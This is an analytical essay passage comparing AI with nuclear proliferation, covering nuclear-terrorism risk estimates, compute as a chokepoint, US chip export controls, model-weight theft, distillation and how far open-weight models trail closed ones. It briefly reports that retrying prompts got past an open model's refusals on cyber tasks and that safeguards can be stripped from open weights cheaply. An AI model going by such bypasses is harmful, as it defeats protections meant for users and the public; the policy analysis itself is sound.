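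The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Bunn shows that halving both the chance of getting material and the chance of building the bomb cuts the ten-year risk from 29 to 8 per cent. He admits that the known attempts suggest a rate of 10 to 20 per cent a year for each group, and that he chose 30 to allow for undetected attempts. At 15 per cent, with his other original inputs, the ten-year risk would be 16 per cent.

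Bunn argues that governments should do the same things even if the probability of an attack is lower than he estimates. He puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1 per cent chance over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion, far more than it costs to guard or remove a few tonnes of uranium.

### Mueller's twenty steps

John Mueller, an American political scientist, thinks the danger is close to zero. He lists about twenty steps a group would have to complete, from finding somebody to supply the material to setting off the finished bomb, and observes that it has to succeed at every one. If the chance of success at each step is 50 per cent, which he considers generous, the chance of completing all twenty is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If the chance at each step is one in three, the overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion.

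The number of steps matters as much as the odds given to each, because someone who keeps splitting a task into smaller steps, and still gives each a 50 per cent chance, can make almost anything look impossible. Michael Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) agrees with Mueller that plots can fail in many places, and that imperfect defences may work well together. But it also considers a path with only ten obstacles and an 80 per cent chance of passing each, which gives about a one in ten chance of success. Bunn uses only three stages.

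A more serious problem with Mueller's calculation is that it treats the steps as independent, so that a group which has passed the first ten is no more likely than any other to pass the eleventh. In practice, a disciplined organisation with money and good scientists is likely to do better than an incompetent one at most steps.

Suppose that one group in ten is highly competent and has a 90 per cent chance at each step, while the other nine have about 45.6 per cent. The average chance at each step is still 50 per cent:

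0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.456 ≈ 0.5

But the chance that a group chosen at random gets through all twenty is now

0.1 × 0.9^20 + 0.9 × 0.456^20 ≈ 0.012

or about one in 82. That is nearly 13,000 times Mueller's figure, from the same average odds and the same number of steps. Almost all of it comes from the competent groups. After ten steps, they would already make up about 99 per cent of those still going.

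The one in ten is invented, and perhaps no group is that good. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda were among the richest and most ambitious groups of their time, and neither got past the first few steps. Mueller could also say that his odds for each step apply to a group that has passed all the earlier ones. Multiplying would then be correct, but he would need to explain why a group that had obtained uranium, recruited scientists and hidden them all for a year would still have only an even chance at something much easier. His list is a good reminder of how much can go wrong, but one in a million is not a measurement of the risk.

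### What years without an attack can prove

*Framing the Questions* (Scouras) reviews the Lugar poll and other attempts to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and finds that they differ widely. As a rough test, the table shows the chance, under each estimate, of no attack between the estimate's date and 2026, assuming a constant annual risk. For Mueller, it uses his figure of one in a million and Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year.

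| Estimate | Risk per year | Risk in ten years | Chance of no attack by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 2007 | 20% | 89% | 1% |
| Allison, 2004 (at least) | 7% | 50% | 22% |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 (average) | 3.4% | 29% | 48% |
| Bunn, 2006 | 3.4% | 29% | 50% |
| Bunn, lower success rates | 0.8% | 8% | 84% |
| Lowest estimate that Bunn cites | 0.1% | 1% | 98% |
| Mueller, twenty even chances | 0.00006% | 0.0006% | over 99.99% |

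Garwin's estimate looks badly wrong, and Allison's looks too high. The other estimates have not been refuted. Five years without an attack could not refute the 16 per cent forecast in Lugar's poll, because that forecast implies no attack five times out of six. Arms Control Wonk (2009) nevertheless joked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the poll's five-year estimates to have been valid.

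Twenty years without an attack are only modest evidence for the sceptics over Bunn. If his figures are right, the chance of no attack in that time was 50 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if the risk is only 1 per cent per decade. Somebody who thought the two estimates equally likely in 2006 should now favour the lower one by about two to one. The record supports Mueller's estimate of one in a million no more than it supports one a thousand times higher.

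Extending the record back to 1945 adds less evidence than it seems to. Bunn argues that until the late 1980s there was probably no group that both wanted a nuclear weapon and had some chance of getting one. If so, the absence of nuclear terrorism in the first forty years doesn't show that a capable group would have failed if it had tried. There have been few attempts since then. If there were six, each with the one-in-five chance of getting material that Bunn assumes, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that all of them failed.

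How groups failed to get nuclear weapons is more informative than the number of years without nuclear terrorism. In every known case, including Aum Shinrikyo's, the group failed at the first barrier, getting usable material, so the record provides almost no evidence of how strong the later barriers are.

It also reflects how few groups wanted a bomb, and that number could change faster than locks or reactors do. With ten capable groups instead of two, and nothing else changed, the ten-year risk in Bunn's example would be 82 per cent instead of 29.

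## Computing power as AI's nearest counterpart to fissile material

Training a leading AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and skilled people can change employers, but compute requires physical chips that somebody has to make, ship and install. Sastry and colleagues therefore consider compute the easiest input for governments to regulate, and it is the strongest candidate for an AI chokepoint. But controlling chips may limit who can train a leading model much more than who can use one, and the argument about small groups depends mostly on use.

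### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip begins as part of a disc of very pure silicon. A factory puts billions of transistors, or tiny switches, on each chip by projecting patterns of light onto the disc, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print with it. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs well over $100 million.

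TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced chips. Other companies design the chips, and most designs for AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company. Google is the main exception. According to *Who owns the world's compute?* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Google gets about three-quarters of its compute from chips it designed itself, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Manufacturers such as Super Micro then build the chips into servers, usually eight to a server. Data centre owners install the servers by the thousand and link them with very fast cables so they can all work on one model.

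AI chip production relies on fewer companies than nuclear equipment production does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each of the dual-use goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies.

The largest data centres are also hard to hide. The largest known, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt, about four times what K-25's power station could supply, and take roughly two years to build. Epoch AI has no inspection rights, yet its explorer *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

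Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that two of the best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were using the equivalent of 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100s respectively at the end of 2025, and both rented nearly all of that compute from cloud companies. A government that wanted to know who was training a leading model could begin by asking a few cloud companies.

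### The price of a leading model

In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimated that it cost about $490 million, and got about the same figure whether it priced the chip time at the H100 rental rate of about $2 an hour or added the cost of wear on the chips to the electricity bill.

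At $2 an hour, that is about 245 million chip-hours, which Colossus 2 could in principle now supply in a week. Those chip-hours would use 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which K-25's power station would have taken 54 days to generate. Developers publish little about their newer models, some of which probably cost more.

Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and the cost is rising about 3.5-fold a year. Better chips roughly account for the difference, since they do about 49 per cent more work per dollar each year (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2).

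The first developer of a model pays for more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a competitor who learns which ones worked can skip many of them. The Manhattan Project similarly paid for three enrichment methods, though later programmes needed only one.

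The supply of AI chips is also growing fast, with the combined computing power of those sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, 60 per cent of the world's AI compute will be less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5, ignoring chips that wear out). The stock of fissile material hardly changes from year to year, and uranium that Oak Ridge enriched in the 1940s would still work in a bomb. A few kilograms of stolen uranium therefore remain dangerous indefinitely, while a batch of smuggled chips soon becomes a small fraction of what a leading developer needs. This helps anyone trying to control chips, because a country that cannot get new ones will fall behind within a few years.

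### Chips as ore, chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues compare AI with uranium in an appendix. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant turns that into low enriched or highly enriched uranium. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training then produces a model that is below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor them. Both technologies can do good or harm. Quality can also be measured numerically in both cases, by the level of enrichment for uranium and by operations per watt for chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could account for chips as they do for nuclear material, using serial numbers and inspections to track them from the factory to the data centre.

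A footnote to the appendix gives a better comparison. A chip processes data, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The main version compares chips to yellowcake, but an enrichment plant uses up its yellowcake, while a chip can be used to train one model after another.

In both versions, the counterpart of highly enriched uranium is the trained model. Every bomb needs its own enriched uranium, whereas a model can be copied any number of times after a single training run. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limitation of the analogy. Published information about bomb design has often not been enough for proliferation, but anyone who has a model's weights can skip the training.

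They also list lesser differences. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a port than uranium. The purpose of highly enriched uranium is easier to guess than that of a capable model. The nuclear rules that look orderly today came out of decades of crises and political fights.

Haydn Belfield, one of the main contributors to that paper, takes the comparison further in his own, which proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the newest chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of leading AI developers. Regulators would need to watch only the five or ten biggest companies. Belfield thinks a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 and five gigawatts of power, which would put it out of reach for almost every company. He acknowledges that the proposal assumes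 more compute will keep producing better models, and that it would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

Treating chips like fissile material has become a common idea. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds the idea in several of the strategies they propose. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also valuable. That is sensible, but it means the comparison's popularity is not evidence that controlling chips would work.

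One of Hatz's more discouraging examples is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An agreement on chips would probably meet the same suspicion if the countries that make them drafted it.

### Temporary monopolies and ordinary uses

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that AI has no excludable input. Chips come closest, according to the essay, but the dominance of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia is likely to be temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. The essay adds that tight controls have not prevented large-scale chip smuggling, and that better algorithms may reduce the need for the newest chips.

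This overstates the case, because the owner of a data centre can in practice keep other people from using its chips, which makes them excludable. The essay's evidence is about whether rivals can make their own chips or do without them, and how well governments guard their borders. Smugglers have also moved highly enriched uranium, and nobody concludes from this that uranium is not excludable.

The essay's claim that export controls provide only temporary safety is better supported. The Manhattan Project's engineers failed to develop a workable centrifuge, but twenty years later, according to Scott Kemp, a small team could build a plant full of them. Making an advanced chip involves many more difficult steps, so catching up may take longer, but no physical law would stop a rich and determined country from catching up.

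The essay also points out that nuclear weapons are close to all or nothing, since even an old, crude one changes how other states treat its owner. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with performance. A country that cannot get enough good chips will have weaker AI than its rivals, or get it later, but it will still have some.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that advanced models depend on finite physical inputs, as nuclear weapons do, and that controls on chips could limit who builds the best ones. Their main objection is that nothing separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since the same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. In nuclear power, they say, reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose, but France and several other countries use plutonium from reprocessing as reactor fuel.

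A weaker form of the contrast holds. Most uranium outside weapons programmes is used to generate electricity, and inspectors can monitor the power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Banks, hospitals, advertisers and film studios use AI chips directly, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers. To check whether one of these customers was doing something dangerous, an inspector might have to examine its computations, which would reveal trade secrets and private data. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments tolerate intrusive nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has so few other uses, which is not true of chips.

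AI chips also ship in large numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

### Export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. They are the best available test of compute as a chokepoint, though a very hard one, because China is a great power with its own chip industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the controls assume governments can check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when somebody diverts it through a third country, and stop a banned customer from renting it. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

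The American government has also allowed some sales. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, while exporters had asked to send 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

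Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China then let in a limited number, case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each cost about $30,000, which is a rough guess, that was 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

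So the Chinese government has lately been restricting imports too. Its own industry benefits, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese chips now dominate the home market. They have not yet closed the gap in scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has just 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. (A comparison of two sites may exaggerate the difference between the countries, since Chinese developers can spread their work over many smaller ones.)

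Smuggling adds an unknown amount. By 1 December 2026, American prosecutors had brought at least five cases over Nvidia equipment (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). A March indictment accuses three people at Super Micro of helping to send at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China and of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). In October, the owner of a Californian company was arrested on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of equipment (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

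These are accusations, but the alleged scale is much larger than anything in the nuclear records. The largest known seizure of smuggled highly enriched uranium was about a tenth of a significant quantity. If the servers in the March case cost $50,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips, enough for a large training run.

A Chinese company can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply significant amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees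 a higher risk of diversion, unless the chips are going to a company with American headquarters and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The rule is only weeks old, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

The controls have not kept Chinese developers from training strong models. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. With more chips, Chinese developers might match or surpass the best closed models, but this cannot be tested.

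Computing power is a weaker chokepoint than fissile material partly because those who control it are not always willing to withhold it. Governments have controlled most fissile material since 1945 and have usually wanted to keep it. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to as many customers as it can, and the American government has wavered between restricting their sale and allowing it.

### Training a leading model and using one

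Compute meets most of the conditions for a chokepoint when the task is training a leading model, but it fails the most important ones when the task is only running a finished model.

| Condition | Training a leading model | Using a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needs this kind of input | Yes | Yes |
| No substitute | Partly: more of the older chips, or better algorithms, may do | No: many kinds of chip will do |
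| Hard to make | Yes | Yes, but millions are already in use |
| Few makers | Yes, for now | Partly: more companies make simpler chips |
| Giving it away leaves less | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders can notice it | Mostly | No |
| Dangerous form separable | No | No |

The barrier to training has delayed China at most. It is much stronger against a poor country or a small company, and stronger still against an armed group. Money would not be the main difficulty for the richest groups. Grok 4's training run would have cost the Islamic State about two to four months of its 2014 income, adjusted for inflation. But the group would have had to rent tens of thousands of chips for months from companies that would want to know who it was, or build a data centre that aircraft could easily find. It would also have needed researchers who knew how to use the chips. These obstacles resemble those that would face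 a group that could afford a centrifuge plant, and are probably about as effective.

A given bomb design needs as much uranium-235 now as it did in 1945, but an AI model of a given ability becomes easier to reproduce as chips and algorithms improve. The compute that goes into a leading model grows fivefold a year, so most people cannot build one, but last year's model is already within reach of more people. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may determine when people get a capability rather than whether they do. If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, controls on training can only delay small groups from reaching it.

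Using a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The compressed version of Mistral's Large 4 runs on four, so the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case, with eight chips each, could have run 260 copies at once. Controls that may have missed billions of dollars' worth of servers cannot keep track of every set of four chips, and most people who want that many can rent them legally anyway. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small amounts of compute alone, because regulating them would intrude on many harmless users. Compute still limits how many copies a user can run.

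The owner of a closed model can refuse to let someone use it, but only while nobody else has the weights. Controls on chips can keep a small group from training a leading model of its own, but they give little protection once someone leaks or releases the weights of an existing one. The fifth step of the argument, that AI has no input a few actors can withhold as governments withhold fissile material, is therefore mostly wrong about training, at least for now, and mostly right about use.

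## Model weights: copying, open release and falling cost

If a thief steals a kilogram of highly enriched uranium, the owner no longer has it, and the police can return it if they catch the thief. A trained AI model is a file, so its developer, its users and a thief can all have copies at the same time, and deleting one doesn't affect the others. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares the risks of AI with those of nuclear technology but considers the speed at which AI spreads the key difference, since models can be distributed at little cost once somebody releases the weights. A file the size of Mistral's Large 4, about a terabyte, takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

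Someone who wants a capable model still has to get a first copy of its weights or build one as good. The developer may release the weights, or someone may steal them. A rival can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, and researchers can find methods that need less compute.

### Release and theft

Open release is the only one of these routes that the owner chooses, and the owner cannot undo it. Users do not need to retrain a released model to get past its refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the institute's cyber tasks, but that repeating the attempt a few times got past the refusals. Users also modify the models they download and publish the results. *The Open-Weight Paradox*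 (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

The best-known leak was of Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, and within about a week, in March, somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

Nuclear accounting would not help against the theft of model weights, because IAEA inspectors look for missing material and nothing is missing after someone copies a file. The owner has to notice the copying itself, for instance by spotting an unexplained terabyte leaving its network. The owner also cannot lock the only copy in a vault, because every data centre that serves customers needs the weights. But a government that stole a rival's best model would probably gain most by using it in secret, so a theft could give the model to one more state without giving it to everybody.

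### Distillation and better methods

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, without needing the stronger model's weights. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that in the spring of 2026 the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights does not prevent distillation, because customers still receive text that could train another model. Nuclear power stations, by comparison, can sell electricity without giving customers any plutonium. An AI company can limit how much each account may ask, but federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers, according to a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security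 Committee and the House committee on China.

That report also finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation. This is hard to check from outside, because Chinese developers also have good researchers of their own. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as American companies crack down on distillation. The crackdown could test the report's finding, but export controls on chips are limiting the same developers at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which caused a slowdown.

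Better methods would spread capability even if nobody distilled or stole anything. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, and data that Epoch AI published in May 2026 give an idea of the scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train and scored 142 on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Ten months later the Chinese model GLM-4.7 scored 145 after 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a seventh as many. Six months after Grok 4 was released, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, roughly equalled its score with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. But Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and nobody outside these companies can say how much of either saving came from better methods and how much from distillation.

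### How far behind open models are

The frontier lag is the time it takes for a capability that first appeared in a leading model to appear in an open-weight or cheap one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this lag, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has produced another.

| Published | Estimate by | Models compared with the best closed ones | Lag |
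|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | A year or less |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
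| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI treated the models like pupils sitting an exam. Its statistical method gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and puts the probability of a correct answer at

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's ability scale, every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given question were about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

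V4 Pro is only about two months behind on DeepSeek's own tests. CAISI's estimate is more convincing, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some non-public ones, which a developer is less likely to have trained on. The gap also varies widely by subject. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one school mathematics competition, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but about 32 per cent on a hard cyber test, against 71 for GPT-5.5.

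Press reports have sometimes said too early that the gap had closed. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to release its weights, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might be gone. Six days later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best closed ones. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But GLM-5.2, the best open model of the previous month, had completed only 11.

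The lag between restricted and open-weight models is no longer long enough to be reassuring. In April 2026 an American developer judged the model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer was reporting that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee adds that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

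For a small group, an open model's capabilities matter more than how far it trails the leading models. If a model good enough to help with some crime is already free to download, the group would gain little from a better one it cannot get. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, similarly argues that the risks of Chinese models in general should be understood in absolute terms.

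Models that run on consumer hardware lag by a year or less, so somebody with a good gaming computer can run, privately and without an account, roughly what the richest companies were offering the year before. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites, the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

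### From a billion dollars to a million

Even if every developer kept its weights secret and safe, a capability would still spread as it became cheaper to train from scratch. Training cost falls more slowly than running cost, and its fall is harder to measure. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of about 2.83 each year (2^(12/8)). Combined with the yearly gain of 49 per cent in the work that chips do per dollar, this makes a fixed capability about 4.2 times cheaper to train each year (2.83 × 1.49).

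If a capability costs $1 billion to train in December 2026, the price in later years would be:

| December | Cost of training |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion |
| 2027 | $240 million |
| 2028 | $56 million |
| 2029 | $13 million |
| 2030 | $3.2 million |
| 2031 | $0.75 million |

If the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, it drops from $1 billion to $1 million in about 4.8 years (ln 1,000 / ln 4.2), in the autumn of 2031. Ho and colleagues thought better methods might halve the computing needed every 5 to 14 months, so the drop could take about three to seven years. With better chips alone, it would take about 17 years.

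The fall in cost could slow for several reasons. The estimate comes from tests of how well models predict text, but much of the newest models' skill at long tasks comes from post-training, which involves human labour that may not get cheaper at the same rate. Leading companies publish less about their methods than they used to, so outsiders have to rediscover more. Chips could become scarce or more expensive. But AI models could speed up the search for better methods, and the GLM-4.7 comparison suggests a faster fall than 4.2 times a year.

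A group like al-Qaeda could easily afford a million dollars, though it would also need people who knew how to train a model. But the earlier rows of the table probably matter more. At $56 million, a great many companies and universities could train the model. If just one of them released it, a terrorist group could download it years before it could have afforded the training. This has no parallel in the history of uranium enrichment, because none of the poor states that could eventually afford it made the enriched uranium available to everyone.

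### Chinese models in American companies

The House report found that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two committees, published it on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month inquiry into three American companies.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built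 its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

The chairmen compare these models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to "rip and replace". They think AI is worse in one respect, because a model is harder to find than a radio on a mast. A company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

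The chairmen are mainly worried about dependence on China, which is a different problem from weak groups becoming stronger, but some of their evidence bears on both. If Congress needs subpoena powers and seven months to learn which models three cooperative companies use, no government will be able to track who has copies of them. Their first recommendation would also work against controlling access, because they want the United States to produce competitive open-weight models of its own. This might well be an improvement for American businesses, but it would also give criminal gangs more models to choose from.

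### What owners can still withhold

A government can cut off access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and all users lost access until 1 July. The department could not have done this to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai released the same month. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of what amounts to a licensing system, although the government's official framework is voluntary.

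The best models are also still closed, and may stay so. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so the open ones are always catching up. This limits equalization, because a defender whose model is always six months better than the attacker's may be able to counter cheap attacks, and Orwell thought a cheap weapon helps the weak only when there is no answer to it. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, however, because most of the people and companies that need defending do not use the best model for their defence, or any model at all.

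Developers could stop releasing weights, and some already hold back their strongest models. Meta used to be the leading American supplier of open weights, but its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, is available only through Meta's own service, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba releases the weights of some Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as hosted services. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Developers give models away partly to win users, and may do so less once they have enough.

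Such a change would lengthen the lag for new capabilities but would not affect models already in circulation. It would have to include nearly every capable developer, because one company that releases its weights can supply the whole world. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had a similar weakness with equipment, but each buyer still had to find a seller, pay for the goods and ship them.

### Time to prepare

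In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that the lag cannot last and asks what to do with it. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards.

Toner separates two things a government might want to control. One is the frontier, meaning the best model at the time, and controls on chips can limit who trains it. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. As the cost of that capability falls, the controls have to reach more and more people. Toner illustrates this by imagining that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned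 a large piece of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer". Once a leading model can do something dangerous, society knows that bad actors will be able to do it before long and has until then to prepare. Operators of power and water systems could improve their security, software companies could build the best models' capabilities into defensive products, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and pay for broader vaccines. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to this kind of adaptation alongside restrictions on models.

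Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, which Toner supports. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities so that preparation starts earlier. In Toner's view, models that help beginners create known disease organisms had already become predictable enough for preparation to begin.

The plan's weakness is how little time it allows. Toner had in mind a lag of months or years, and AISI now puts it at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing a single Chinese model inside one of its larger systems could take six months. A water company with old equipment and a small technical staff is unlikely to rebuild its security any faster, and a new vaccine usually takes years. Toner concedes that the buffer may prove too short and that several threats might arrive at once, but still thinks the plan is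 a better use of effort than trying to stop the spread. As the lag shortens, the plan depends more on forecasting and on work that should already have started.

### Muskets or tanks

In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), Jay Stanley, who works on technology and privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union, would be glad to see capable models spread. He borrows Orwell's distinction between tanks and muskets. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it looked to him like a tank because only a few giant companies could build such a model. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that AI would be more like a musket, because more companies could build models, compressed versions could do useful work on a personal computer, and open models had a plausible chance of competing with the best.

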